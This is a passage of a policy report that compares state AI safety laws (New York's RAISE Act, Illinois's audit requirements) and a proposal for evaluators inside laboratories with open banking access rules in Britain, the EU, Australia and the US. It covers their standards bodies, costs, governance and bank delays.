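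New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. The act creates a rule-making office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains that this office will enforce some provisions and the attorney general others. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes changes agreed with the governor that were due to cap penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

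Advocates pushed for mandatory outside audits in both states, but neither final law included them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) does require a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on its findings. However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, which may hesitate to criticise a client that could hire someone else next year.

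The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether it has substantially complied with the act's requirements for its safety framework and related reports. This is narrower than assessing whether the model is safe. If a framework relied on a weak test for dangerous biological knowledge, an auditor could confirm that the developer had run the test as promised without finding out how much of that knowledge the model had.

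The auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. This part of the act does not mention access to the model or its weights, so an auditor who wanted to run new tests would have to argue that the audit required those tests. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Officials also receive the redacted copy, so the auditor may see more than the state does.

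Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). These penalties are small for a company with over $500 million in revenue, and far below the EU's maximum. The state can also charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running the scheme. Illinois passed the act despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. If a federal law with equivalent requirements, including audits, comes into force, the state can let developers comply with that instead.

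The Illinois act's definition of deployment excludes giving a third party a model mainly for research or evaluation. A developer can therefore let researchers study an unreleased model without publishing the report that the act requires at deployment. This removes a possible reason for turning researchers away, but the developer can still refuse.

### Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside laboratories

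In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for laws that go further. They would require frontier developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and have evaluators working inside their laboratories. They would also let the government stop risky training, and might make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has begun embedding evaluators voluntarily, with METR and Accenture.

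David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry gets rules that serve its own interests, such as rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Suspicion is reasonable when a leading company proposes the rules for its own market. A revenue threshold like the one in the state laws would answer part of the objection by exempting small rivals.

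Much would also depend on who chose the evaluators. If developers chose and paid them, the arrangement would be close to an Illinois audit with much better access. If a public body did, it would be closer to an EU inspection and harder for the industry to use for its own purposes. Independent researchers would still need a separate right of access to study questions that interested neither the company nor the government.

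## What did open banking laws require, of whom and for whom?

Open banking laws gave outside firms a right of access that does not depend on the company's permission, which AI laws have so far not given researchers. To create this right, lawmakers in four regimes had to decide which companies must give access, what they must share and with whom, what the customer must agree to, and who pays, and they made different choices.

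In Britain, the CMA's *Retail Banking Market Investigation Order 2017* imposed the remedy the regulator had chosen after its inquiry into banking. The EU's second Payment Services Directive, PSD2 (*Directive (EU) 2015/2366*), set requirements that member states had to write into national law, and the EU later added technical standards that applied directly. Australia's Consumer Data Right began with banks, under the *Competition and Consumer (Consumer Data Right) Rules 2020* issued by the country's competition regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC). In the United States, the CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024) implemented Section 1033 of a 2010 law on consumer finance. That mandate later stalled, although the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still included its rules for third parties in July 2026.

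The table describes each regime as first written.

| | UK Order | EU: PSD2 and technical standards | Australia | US rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must open up | Nine named banking groups | Every provider of payment accounts that customers can use online | The four largest banks first, then most others | Banks with more than about $850 million in assets, card issuers, digital wallets and similar firms |
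| What they must open | Current accounts, for reading data and starting payments | Payment accounts, for reading data and starting payments | Deposit accounts, cards, loans and other products in stages, for reading only | Data on bank accounts and credit cards, plus the details needed to start a payment |
| Who may ask | Approved third parties | Firms authorised or registered for these services | Accredited firms, and customers themselves | Third parties that follow the authorisation procedure, and customers themselves |
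| How third parties qualify | A whitelist, unless regulators already oversee them sufficiently | Approval by a national regulator, with insurance | Accreditation, with tests of character, security and insurance | No licence; a signed disclosure and promises to the customer |
| Customer's consent | Explicit | Explicit | Express and specific, for up to 12 months, plus approval at the bank | Express, informed and signed, for up to a year at a time |
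| Price | Free | No set price; no unjustified discrimination | Free for required data; banks may charge for extra data | Free |
| Deadline | 13 January 2018 | 13 January 2018 for national laws; 14 September 2019 for the technical standards | 1 July 2020 for the first customer data from the four largest banks | 1 April 2026 to 1 April 2030, by size |

### Nine banks or all of them

The CMA named nine firms that had to comply. Six had to do so across the United Kingdom (RBS, Lloyds, Barclays, HSBC, Nationwide and Santander) and three in Northern Ireland only (Danske, Bank of Ireland and Allied Irish). Because the firms were named, none could argue that the duty applied to someone else, and the regulator had to enforce it against only nine firms.

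The Order was narrow in other ways too, because the CMA could use it only to fix the competition problems it had found. It covered personal current accounts and the current accounts of businesses with turnover below £6.5 million, but not savings accounts or credit cards. A customer who wanted to see her current account and credit card in one budgeting app could rely on the Order only for the current account.

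PSD2 covered any payment account that a customer could use online, whatever the size of the provider. Britain was then an EU member, so its banks had to follow both sets of rules. As a result, the deadlines in Open Banking's *Read/Write Data API Specification*, a technical document for the British scheme, differed by account. The nine banks had until the end of August 2018 to upgrade their current accounts to the new version, while other accounts under PSD2 followed the later EU timetable.

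Universal coverage means that customers do not lose their rights by choosing a small bank. But the small bank then has to build and run an interface that few of its customers may ever use. The EU's technical standards offered a way to limit that cost. A bank could either build a dedicated interface (an API for third parties) or let third parties use the same online banking pages as its customers, provided that they could identify themselves. The second option is close to screen scraping, except that the bank knows who is logging in. A later British version, *Article 31 Access interface options* from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), allowed only a dedicated interface for specified providers and accounts.

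Australia and the United States phased in their requirements, starting with the largest banks. The ACCC began with the four largest banks and simple products such as savings accounts and cards, leaving mortgages and business loans for later. A smaller bank that obtained accreditation to receive other banks' data had to start sharing its own earlier than it otherwise would have. The CFPB set five deadlines by size, giving the smallest covered banks four years longer than the largest, and exempted banks below the threshold. Customers of an exempt bank would have had no right to their data under the rule, although they may need outside services as much as other banks' customers do.

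### A list of data or whatever the customer sees

The EU's technical standards required banks to give account information services the same information that customers could get by looking at their accounts directly, except for sensitive payment data such as login credentials. This parity rule needs no updating, because third parties automatically gain access to anything new that a bank shows its customers. Its weakness is that a bank whose website gives customers poor data only has to give third parties the same poor data.

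The CFPB instead listed the data that banks had to share: transactions, balances, payment details, terms and conditions, upcoming bills, and basic contact information. For transactions, 24 months of history was enough. The CFPB also listed what banks could withhold, including confidential commercial information such as the algorithm behind a credit score. But this exception did not cover every input or output of such an algorithm. For example, a bank could withhold the formula it used to set a customer's interest rate, but it had to share the rate.

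Australia's list went further in some respects, covering up to seven years of transactions on an open account and any prices or features that the customer had negotiated individually. Negotiated prices matter for comparison services because a customer who has negotiated a lower mortgage rate needs a comparison with the rate she pays, which may be well below the one the bank advertises.

With a list, both sides know what to build and a regulator can check specific items. However, the list includes only what its drafters thought of, and someone has to revise it when products change.

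### Reading an account or paying from it

An app with read-only access can expose a customer's private information, but it can't move her money. Letting an app start payments is more dangerous. It is also more useful to competitors, because a shop could then take payment straight from a bank account without using a card network.

The 2020 Australian rules allowed outside firms only to read data, while the UK Order and PSD2 also allowed them to start payments. Under PSD2, firms that start payments, called payment initiation service providers, may not hold the customer's money at any point in the transaction, change the amount or the recipient, or ask for data that the payment does not require. The bank must treat a payment order from one of these firms as if the customer had sent it directly, with no difference in timing, priority or charges unless there is an objective reason.

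The American rule fell between the two. It did not require banks to carry out payment orders sent through the interface, but they had to hand over the information needed to start a payment, such as an account number and routing number. The third party could then use the ordinary bank transfer network. A bank could supply a substitute number, called a token. This protects the customer if the number leaks, but a bank could also design tokens that work badly with rivals' services, so the CFPB forbade banks from using tokens as a pretext to restrict competition.

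### Who decides which firms get in

Somebody has to keep out fraudsters and careless firms. If the bank does this vetting, it can also keep out its competitors.

The EU made national regulators responsible for approving firms. A firm that only reads accounts or starts payments never holds customers' money, so PSD2 did not require it to keep the capital reserves that other payment firms need, but it did have to carry professional indemnity insurance or a comparable guarantee. Once approved in one country, it could offer its services in others. Under the technical standards, each firm identifies itself to the bank with a digital certificate that contains its authorisation number, its role and the name of its regulator, so a computer can check its approval. A bank that also required firms to register with it risked creating an "obstacle", a feature of the interface that unlawfully hinders third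 parties.

Australia also had a public body decide which firms could get access, and its test was more demanding. An applicant had to be a "fit and proper person", have adequate insurance or a comparable guarantee, follow detailed security steps, and belong to an outside scheme for resolving complaints. A rejected applicant could appeal to a tribunal. At first there was only one level of accreditation, so a small budgeting app had to meet the same standard as a large data company. The government relaxed this in stages. From October 2020, an accredited intermediary could collect data on behalf of other accredited firms (HSF Kramer, *Consumer data right increased role for intermediaries*, 2020). Amendments made a year later added sponsored accreditation from February 2022 (Australian Government, 2021).

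The United States had no licence for third parties, and the CFPB did not create one. Instead, a third party needed separate authorisation for each customer. It had to give the customer a disclosure naming itself, the bank, the service and the types of data, promise to follow the CFPB rule's limits on using the data, and get the customer's signature. This made it easy for firms to enter the market, but nobody had vetted them before they approached a bank.

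The CFPB therefore let banks refuse access because of risk. A refusal had to relate directly to a specific risk the bank knew about, such as poor data security, and the bank had to apply the same policy to everyone. A bank could always refuse a firm that offered no evidence of adequate security. Certification by a body the CFPB recognised would have counted in the firm's favour. These limits were sensible, but the bank still made the first decision about a firm that might be its rival. A start-up that a bank wrongly refused could have run out of money before anyone corrected the mistake.

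The UK Order called for whitelisting to approve third parties "fairly and quickly" unless existing regulation was sufficient. It left the details to the body that would write the standards.

### Why PSD2 required no contract

PSD2 states, for both payments and account information, that providing the service "shall not be dependent on the existence of a contractual relationship" between the third party and the bank. This may be the directive's most important provision for a firm seeking access.

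Under PSD2, an approved firm can connect to a bank without first agreeing a contract with it. If banks could insist on a contract, a bank could accept third-party access in principle and then spend two years negotiating. It could demand a fee for every request, forbid an app to recommend other banks' products, or ask a ten-person company to accept unlimited liability. An app that needed connections to 50 banks would face 50 such negotiations, and customers would have little use for the app until most of the negotiations were finished.

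Contracts are useful, however, especially for deciding who pays when something goes wrong, and PSD2 had to set those rules itself. If money leaves an account without the customer's permission, her bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day, even if the payment went through a third party. If the third party was liable, it must immediately compensate the bank. The third party also has to prove that its part of the transaction worked properly. The insurance requirement makes the bank more likely to get its money back.

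PSD2 also replaced the termination clause that a contract would contain. A bank may block a third party only for objectively justified and documented reasons relating to unauthorised or fraudulent access. It must tell the customer why, unless doing so would compromise security or break another law. It must also immediately report the incident to its regulator, which reviews the decision after the bank has acted.

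Banks and third parties could still make voluntary agreements. For example, the technical standards let an app refresh a customer's data up to four times a day when she is not using it, and more often if the bank agrees and she consents. The American rule had no equivalent ban on requiring a contract, although its limits on fees and refusals removed some of the terms a bank might have demanded.

### What the customer has to agree to

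All four regimes make access depend on the customer's consent, but they differ on whether the bank may check it.

In Australia, the customer must agree once with the app and again with her bank. The app first asks her to choose which types of data it may collect, for what uses and for how long, up to 12 months. It may not tick the boxes for her or bundle the request with other permissions, and it must remind her that her consent is still active if she has gone 90 days without using its consent page or receiving a reminder. The bank then asks her to authorise the disclosure. The ACCC prohibited banks from adding steps or offering alternative services during this process, so a bank cannot, for instance, interrupt it to advertise its own budgeting tool.

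The CFPB made the third party responsible for obtaining consent but let the bank ask the customer to confirm which accounts and types of data she meant. In the EU, by contrast, the customer still proves her identity through the bank's login, but additional checks by the bank of the consent she gave the third party can count as an obstacle. A second check protects people from apps that lie about what their users agreed to. It also lets the bank discourage customers, and each extra screen probably makes some of them give up.

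Consent also limits what a third party can do with the data. PSD2 restricts an account information service to the task that the customer explicitly requested. The CFPB ruled that targeted advertising, cross-selling and selling the data were not part of any other service, so a budgeting app could not require customers to agree to them. Australian firms could not ask for permission to sell a customer's data unless they had first removed anything that could identify her.

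These rules serve customers and the firms they choose, but do little for someone who wants to study the bank. An economist investigating whether banks charge poorer people more would have no right to a sample of accounts, and would have to recruit individual customers through a firm entitled to collect their data. The UK and Australian regimes did open some information to everyone, including prices, fees and eligibility criteria, without restrictions on its use. The economist could use this to compare banks' advertised terms, but it would not show what customers actually pay.

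### Free access and paid extras

The UK Order and the CFPB's rule in the United States both made access free. The CFPB banned charges for setting up and maintaining the interface, as well as for each request. Without such a ban, a bank could set a price its rivals could not afford and still say its data were open to all.

PSD2's articles on access set no price. A bank may not charge more for a payment made through a third party than for one the customer makes directly, unless it has an objective reason. For account information, PSD2 has only a general rule against unjustified discrimination. But since the bank can't insist on a contract with the third party, it has no obvious way to impose a fee.

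When access is free, banks bear the cost and have no commercial reason to build anything better than the law requires. Australia addressed this by dividing the data into two sets. Banks had to share "required" data for free, but they could choose whether to share "voluntary" data, such as details of a direct debit taken more than 13 months earlier, and could charge for it. If an app planned to pass the fee on to a customer, it had to tell her the amount and let her decline to share the data that carried the fee. The division protects basic access while letting banks earn money from sharing more. It works only as long as the required set contains what third parties need, because banks would rather sell useful data than give it away.

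### What the laws left for others to write

None of the four laws contained a complete technical specification. Lawmakers would have struggled to write one, and it would soon have gone out of date.

The CMA required the nine banks it was regulating to set up and fund an implementation body to write common standards for data formats, security, permissions and customer redress. Out-Law News' *CMA order puts onus on industry to set detail of open banking standards* reported this as leaving the detail to the banks. However, an independent trustee, whose appointment needed the CMA's approval, could give the banks binding instructions. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *Open APIs/Data Access Requirements Framework* noted that other interested parties could join advisory groups to help shape the standards.

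In the EU, the European Banking Authority was responsible for preparing the technical standards, which mostly describe what an interface must achieve. They require banks to follow communication standards from international or European standardisation organisations, without specifying which ones. Two banks could therefore comply with the rules but build interfaces so different that an app needed separate software for each.

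Australia combined detailed rules on consent with separate data standards, which banks and accredited firms both had to follow. The standards set data formats, but the ACCC also allowed them to add grounds on which a bank could refuse a request, so whoever wrote them had some power over the right to data access.

The CFPB left formats to private standard-setting bodies, which could apply for recognition lasting up to five years. To qualify, a body had to be open to all interested parties, including consumer groups, and no single interest could dominate its decisions. Following a recognised standard would be evidence, but not proof, that a bank had complied.

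The American rule was also the most detailed of the four in many places, but Sidley's *CFPB Releases Final Rule on Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024) warned that nobody could fully understand it without the long explanation published alongside it. Detail helps a company that wants to comply, but a reluctant one can use it to find gaps. The CFPB therefore added a general ban on evasion. A bank must not do anything that it knows, or should know, is likely to make the data unusable or materially discourage access. The rule gives the example of a bank that asks the customer to confirm a request through a slow, unfamiliar channel. The bank may ask for confirmation, but not in a way that causes a long delay.

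Brazil put more of these decisions in one place. Its central bank and the National Monetary Council, which sets financial policy, created its open banking regime by joint resolution in 2020. The largest banks had to share data, while smaller institutions could choose to join. Only institutions authorised by the central bank could take part, and those that wanted to receive customers' data had to be willing to share their own. The central bank helped write the access rules and also licensed and supervised both sides, so it could put pressure on a reluctant bank without relying on another regulator.

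## Who wrote the technical standards, and what did it cost?

In Britain, nine banks had to set up and pay for a company to write the technical standards for open banking. The CMA expected the company and its trustee to cost the industry no more than £20 million. By October 2021 the cost had exceeded £150 million. The EU left the work to competing industry groups, Australia gave it to a public body, and the United States relied on an industry association.

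Even when an app has a legal right to data, its programmers need to know how to fetch them. One bank might record a £12 lunch as "-12.00", and another as "12.00" with a separate label for money going out. An app that missed the label would count the lunch as income. Someone also has to decide how an app proves its identity and what message it gets when a customer's permission has expired.

If 50 banks each settle these questions differently, 200 apps need 50 connections each, or 10,000 in total, and have to repair them whenever a bank changes something. With a common standard, each bank builds one interface and each app builds one connection, or 250 in total. The actual reduction in work is smaller, because banks interpret standards differently and apps still have to test their software with each bank. Apps can instead connect through an aggregator, but they then depend on it and its prices.

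A common standard also saves less work when there are few companies to connect to. A researcher studying models from five AI developers would have to learn only five interfaces, although differences between those interfaces could make results hard to compare.

### How the British body worked

A working group set up by the Treasury in 2015 proposed a dedicated body to plan and deliver open banking, and the CMA adopted the idea. Payments UK, a trade association, created the body for the banks in October 2016, four months before the CMA issued its Order. Its legal name was Open Banking Limited, but most people called it the Open Banking Implementation Entity.

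The independent trustee chaired the company and made the final decisions on technical design. The trustee also drew up a project plan, the roadmap, that turned the Order's general principles into specific tasks for the banks. The CMA had to approve the roadmap and any changes to it. Banks and other interested parties could argue their case in a steering group, where a bank might ask for an extra login screen, for instance, but the group had no power to decide.

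The standard for public information, such as prices, was due by 31 March 2017, and the standard for reading accounts and starting payments by 13 January 2018, to match the EU's deadline for PSD2. Some of those involved thought this timetable unrealistic, but the CMA kept it, partly because the trustee could ask for more time if the EU's technical standards were late.

A second trustee took over in April 2017, after the first became seriously ill. The CMA approved revised roadmaps in November 2017, July 2018 and May 2020, sometimes because banks needed more time and sometimes because there were new requirements. The last of the nine banks, Allied Irish, finished in 2024, according to Open Banking Limited's *CMA confirms full completion of Open Banking Roadmap* (2024). That was more than six years after the original deadline, but by then the banks were also delivering things that were not in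 the first plan, such as a way for an app to move money repeatedly between a customer's own accounts.

### Why the bill grew

An anonymous complaint about the company in 2020 led to two reviews. Alison White's *Investigation of Open Banking Limited* (2021) examined how the company's leaders had run it. White had no earlier connection with the company or the CMA, and a law firm carried out 61 interviews for her. Kirstin Baker's *Open Banking Lessons Learned Review* (2022) then examined the CMA's own role. Baker sat on the CMA's board as a non-executive director.

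Baker compares £20 million with more than £150 million, and both figures cover only the company, not what the banks spent on their own systems. Part of the overrun was due to time, because the CMA had planned for about two years and the project was still going after more than five. But the company also cost more per year than planned, at about £30 million (£150 million over five years) instead of £10 million (£20 million over two). Across nine banks, £30 million a year averages a little over £3 million each, though they did not necessarily pay equal shares.

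White found several reasons for the higher spending. The original estimate was based on the banks lending the company staff. Instead, the company hired contractors, who cost more, and at one stage it had about 200 people. Contractors made sense for a short project, but the company kept relying on them long after it was clear the work would take years.

The work also grew. PSD2 added requirements, and the banks themselves had approved some of the other additions. The second trustee read the Order more ambitiously than the first, as permission to promote open banking generally and encourage more firms to use it. White thought the pandemic and the banks' failure to deliver the original work on time might also have raised costs.

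Managers were under less pressure to get good value because the banks' money was guaranteed and there was little outside scrutiny. The company had no written purchasing policy until May 2019. But White found no corruption, and the company did check contractors' pay against market rates. She did not work out how much of the £150 million paid for extra work and how much was waste, so it would be wrong to treat the whole overrun as mismanagement.

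Baker blamed the CMA for not revisiting its cost estimate. The CMA had expected its open banking remedy to cost the industry only a little more than complying with PSD2, which banks had to do anyway. Baker thought that once the July 2018 roadmap made it obvious that the project would be larger and longer, the CMA should have asked why costs had risen and whether the company was still set up in the right way.

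### A trustee with two jobs

The trustee ran Open Banking Limited, the company that wrote the standards, and also monitored whether the banks were following them. These jobs could conflict. If the company published a specification late and a bank then missed its deadline, the trustee would have had to decide how far his own company was at fault. His legal duties as a director of the company would also not always match his duties under the Order.

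The banks had to use their "best endeavours" to make sure the company followed its agreed governance arrangements, but those arrangements gave them no obvious way to do so. Nobody was sure whether the banks could approve the budget or how much financial information they were entitled to see. There was good reason not to give them full control, since they could have underfunded the body that was policing them, but nobody else was watching the spending closely either.

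The company's board had two members for most of the second trustee's time in charge, and he was the sole director after the other resigned. White concluded that "too much power was vested in one individual". Some contractors had outside businesses connected to their work, and the company did little to control the risk that they would use their position to win customers. White found no conclusive evidence that anyone had done so. She found a "toxic" workplace where bullying was common and managers handled complaints badly, which she attributed partly to the reliance on contractors. The company also filed its 2018 accounts 70 days late.

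The CMA had a chance to fix some of this earlier. In late 2019, the trustee himself suggested adding better corporate governance to the roadmap, including an independent director. CMA staff thought this belonged in later discussions about the future of open banking and did not pass the suggestion on to senior management. The team overseeing the project had three to six people, all with other responsibilities, and no dedicated project manager.

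Baker thought formal review points would probably have caught the problems sooner. The Order let the CMA change the company's governance at any time, but did not require anyone to check at a set date whether arrangements made for a two-year project still suited a longer one. The CMA's leadership did not look at the project properly until mid-2020. Baker recommended scheduling such reviews in future projects, especially where the scope, cost or timetable was likely to change. She also wanted the CMA to consider from the start how a project would end and who would take over.

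The trustee, Imran Gulamhuseinwala, resigned in October 2021. The CMA's *Update on Open Banking* accepted White's conclusion that the regulator and the banks shared responsibility for the weak governance. The company then appointed independent directors and a chief executive, and the CMA rewrote the rules on the company's funding and governance to make clear who was responsible for what, as described in the CMA's *Updated governance arrangements for Open Banking*.

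### Why Baker defended an order with so little technical detail

Despite all this, Baker thought the CMA had been right to set out principles in the Order and leave the technical decisions to the trustee. Open banking was new, and nobody could have specified in 2017 everything the banks would need to build. A detailed list would also have been hard to change, because the CMA might have had to amend the Order each time the engineers found a better method or a deadline moved. The trustee could instead propose a new roadmap.

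Her other reason was speed. By law, the CMA had six months after its final report to issue an order, and it could extend that once by four months. It also wanted the banks to start in time for PSD2. Writing a full specification first would have made this timetable very difficult to meet.

Baker also credited this approach with helping to avoid the data security problems people had initially feared. That claim is harder to establish, because nobody knows what would have happened under a more detailed order. Her broader judgment that the technical work succeeded is more convincing, even though she was reviewing her own organisation. White, who was highly critical of how the company treated its staff, also thought its leaders had done "a good job" of delivering the technical solutions.

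The lack of detail caused arguments. Some people claimed that parts of the company's work went beyond what the Order allowed, a disputed point of law that White's investigation did not settle. The banks on one side and the trustee and the CMA on the other came to mistrust each other, and White thought each was partly to blame.

Most of the damage came from leaving the governance vague. The CMA could not have known in 2017 exactly how an app should request a list of transactions three years later, but it could still have decided who approved the budget, who appointed the directors and who would hear a complaint about the trustee.

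### Competing standards in Europe, one public standard in Australia

Because the EU's rules did not set a technical standard, several groups wrote their own. The Berlin Group, an alliance of banks and payment organisations from across Europe, produced one of the most widely used. STET, a payments company owned by French banks, wrote another, and the Polish Bank Association led work on a third. The Berlin Group's standard gave banks a choice of methods, such as whether customers logged in on the bank's own page or entered their details in the third party's app. A third party could therefore need different software to connect to two banks that followed the same standard.

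The EU avoided a large bill for one central body, but third parties and aggregators had to build and maintain more connections, and their costs are scattered across hundreds of companies' accounts. The British overrun is easy to see because a single company spent the money. Without a comparable European total, nobody can say which approach was cheaper overall.

In Australia, a public official called the Data Standards Chair issues the standards, with support from a Data Standards Body that started in the national science agency and later moved to the Treasury. Anyone can comment on drafts. Because the government funds the body, banks cannot weaken it by withholding money, but it has to compete with other public services for funding. Banks still have to pay for changes to their own systems each time the standards change.

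In the United States, the main standard comes from the Financial Data Exchange, a non-profit association founded in 2018 whose members include banks, aggregators and app companies. The CFPB recognised it as a standard-setting body in January 2025. Its members know the technology and have to use the standard, which should make it practical. But the association cannot force a bank to adopt the standard, and it may struggle to agree on anything its larger members strongly oppose.

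Britain combined features of these systems. The industry provided the money, an independent trustee made the decisions, and a regulator could force the banks to comply. A bank could not avoid the standard by choosing a different one or refusing to agree. The trustee's power was therefore useful as well as risky, and a successor would need to keep some of it, with better supervision.

### Replacing the British body

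The effort to replace Open Banking Limited has already lasted longer than the company was meant to. In March 2022, the CMA, the Treasury and two financial regulators announced a joint committee to oversee the next stage. The regulators have since wound that committee down, and the FCA now leads the work, according to its *FS25/4* (2025), which sets out how the successor should operate.

The legal basis for open banking is changing too. According to Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked*, the Data (Use and Access) Act, passed in June 2025, should give open banking its own statutory basis and allow similar schemes in other sectors. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations 2025* (2025) reported that the relevant part of the Act would take effect in August 2025. Open banking still needs detailed regulations under the Act. In the UK government's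 *Modernising payment services regulation*, ministers committed to putting these before Parliament by the end of 2026. The FCA expects the legislation to let it set open banking rules itself.

Under the FCA's design, the successor would be a not-for-profit company that sets standards, checks how well banks' interfaces perform and reports to the FCA. It would have no enforcement powers, according to Neopay's *FCA outlines vision for new open banking standards body*. The company's head would therefore not have to police the banks as the old trustee did, but a third party with a serious complaint about a bank might have to wait for the FCA to act.

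The FCA cannot order firms to create the successor until it has the new powers. It asked the industry to agree on an organisation to lead the design, and Open Banking Limited and the Smart Data Group came forward. KPMG's *Open Banking Future Entity Industry Evaluation Recommendation Report* (2026) says that an industry panel gave Open Banking Limited 63.88 points out of 76 and the Smart Data Group 46. The panel valued Open Banking Limited's experience of running the existing standards, but some members questioned its independence, worried about cost overruns and wanted a more detailed budget.

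Those worries are reasonable given the company's history, and an existing body may also tend to design a successor like itself. Trade associations were more enthusiastic, calling the result "decisive, clear and unambiguous" in the *Joint industry letter on the Future Entity*, which the Electronic Money Association published in May 2026. Leading the design does not guarantee that Open Banking Limited will run the final body.

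Ezechi Britton became independent chair of the group steering the design in September 2026, according to bobsguide's *Ezechi Britton Appointed Independent Chair to Lead Design of UK Open Banking* (2026). Open Banking Limited remains responsible for running the existing services until the successor is ready to take over.

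## How did banks delay or degrade access?

British banks missed deadlines, published wrong data and left features unfinished. In the EU, some banks also made customers go through extra steps to use outside apps, and in 2020 the European Banking Authority had to decide which of those steps were unlawful. However, one of the most damaging steps came from the regulators' own rules.

### Missed deadlines in Britain

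The nine banks under the UK Order had until 13 January 2018 to let third parties read current accounts and start payments. In late 2017, six of them told the CMA they would miss this date for some accounts or functions. On 19 December the CMA set new dates and issued each of the six with directions, which are binding instructions to a firm that is breaking an order.

The table covers five of the six banks. The CMA lifted the directions to the sixth, Nationwide, on 6 March 2018. The new dates in the table come from a list in the New Statesman, a British magazine, and the dates on which the directions ended come from the CMA.

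| Bank | What was late | New date | CMA lifted the directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBS | Business accounts on one online platform | 12 February 2018 | 27 February 2018 |
| HSBC | Payments from HSBC accounts; all access at its brands First Direct and M&S Bank | 28 February and 30 April 2018 | 13 June 2018 |
| Barclays | All access | 7 February 2018 | 20 July 2018 |
| Bank of Ireland | Account data, then payments | 3 August and 7 September 2018 | 12 December 2018 |
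| Santander | About 40,000 business customers of its subsidiary Cater Allen | January 2019 | 29 September 2021 |

A bank may have delivered some time before the CMA lifted its directions, because the CMA waited for confirmation that the bank had complied.

The CMA's *Directions to HSBCG issued under the Retail Banking Market Investigation Order 2017* (2017) moved the deadline and also required HSBC to pay for an outside expert, chosen from the CMA's list, to check progress at First Direct. Two senior managers had to sign each progress report. Until a brand had opened its own customers' data, HSBC could not use that brand to offer services built on other banks' open banking data, so a late brand could not profit from rivals that had been on time. A similar rule applied to payments.

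Santander's delay lasted longest. Cater Allen was moving its customers to a new computer system, and Santander planned to deliver open banking through that system, so every delay to the move also delayed access. The CMA's *Variation to Directions to Santander* records that the promised date slipped from January 2019 to the end of June, then August, November and March 2020. Santander said at one point that tests had revealed technical problems, and at another that the new system needed time to settle after some customers had moved. By the end of 2019 it had moved about 15,000 of the 40,000 customers. In March 2020 the CMA demanded a deadline for every remaining step and a report every two weeks, but it did not lift the directions for another 18 months.

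Banks also missed a later deadline, 13 March 2019, for app-to-app redirection. When a customer connects a budgeting app on her phone, this feature opens her bank's app so she can log in as usual, perhaps with a fingerprint. Finextra's *CMA chides big banks for Open Banking delays* reported that without it, users had to share data from a desktop computer.

On 1 April 2019 the CMA issued directions to the five banks that had not fully delivered the feature: Bank of Ireland, Danske, HSBC, Lloyds and Santander. It lifted the directions to Lloyds in August 2019 and to HSBC a year later. Bank of Ireland had warned six months before the deadline that it would be late, and had proposed September 2019. According to the CMA's *Directions to BoI issued under the Retail Banking Market Investigation Order 2017*, the bank then found that it could not give firm dates for this feature or several others due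 at the same time. The CMA did not lift its directions to the bank until June 2023.

Allied Irish avoided directions in both rounds but finished last. The banks had until July 2022 to let apps make repeated transfers between a customer's own accounts (known in the industry as sweeping). Six months after that deadline, *Roadmap Progress* (2023), from the Open Banking Implementation Entity (OBIE), listed Allied Irish and Bank of Ireland as not having started. The CMA wrote to both banks about the breach in June 2023. Allied Irish then planned to deliver by the end of March 2024, according to *OBIE update on remaining Roadmap items* (Prevett, 2023), written on the CMA's behalf. Open Banking Limited reported that the bank kept to that plan, which put delivery 20 months after the original deadline.

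A 20-month delay in access would prevent an evaluator from testing an AI model before its release, whereas a budgeting app can still serve customers once it gets access.

### Wrong data and unreliable connections

The Order also required banks to publish accurate information about their products so that comparison services could use it. According to the CMA, some of Bank of Ireland's information was wrong from October 2019 until April 2022. The bank reported eleven wrong or outdated references to its current accounts, including errors about charges.

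The CMA found that Allied Irish had understated its borrowing rates on two webpages, on one of them for almost 14 months from July 2022. A comparison service that relied on those figures would have made the bank look cheaper than it was. The CMA also sent public letters to HSBC, Lloyds and TSB about breaking its rules on informing customers about products and services.

Between May 2018 and July 2019, about one in five requests from apps for permission to read accounts at the nine banks was not completed, but the figures do not show how many of these failures were the banks' fault. Open Banking's *Reducing the negative impact of 90 days re-authentication*, a paper on possible changes to the British system, reports that apps sent 6.1 million requests and that customers and banks completed 4.9 million. The rest could have failed because of technical errors, or because customers got lost on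 a bank's login page or changed their minds.

Some banks took months to turn a finished interface for sweeping into a dependable one. Each bank had to trial the feature with a limited group of third parties so that engineers could find and fix faults before its general release. Bank of Ireland delivered its version in August 2023 but did not complete this trial until May 2024. Allied Irish needed five months. Counting only delivery dates would make access appear to begin months earlier than it did for most third parties.

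A bank could also cut off screen scraping before its API worked. Scraping can fail as soon as a bank starts sending login codes to its customers' phones, and from September 2019 EU rules called for a second check of this kind. If a bank added the codes before it had a working API, a small business could lose the link between its account and its accounting software. Banks without a dedicated interface had a duty to open their ordinary online banking pages to third parties, which offered some protection. Blocked scraping is less well documented in Britain than delays, and none of the open banking directions that the CMA issued in 2017 and 2019 was about it.

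### Which extra steps did the EU rule out?

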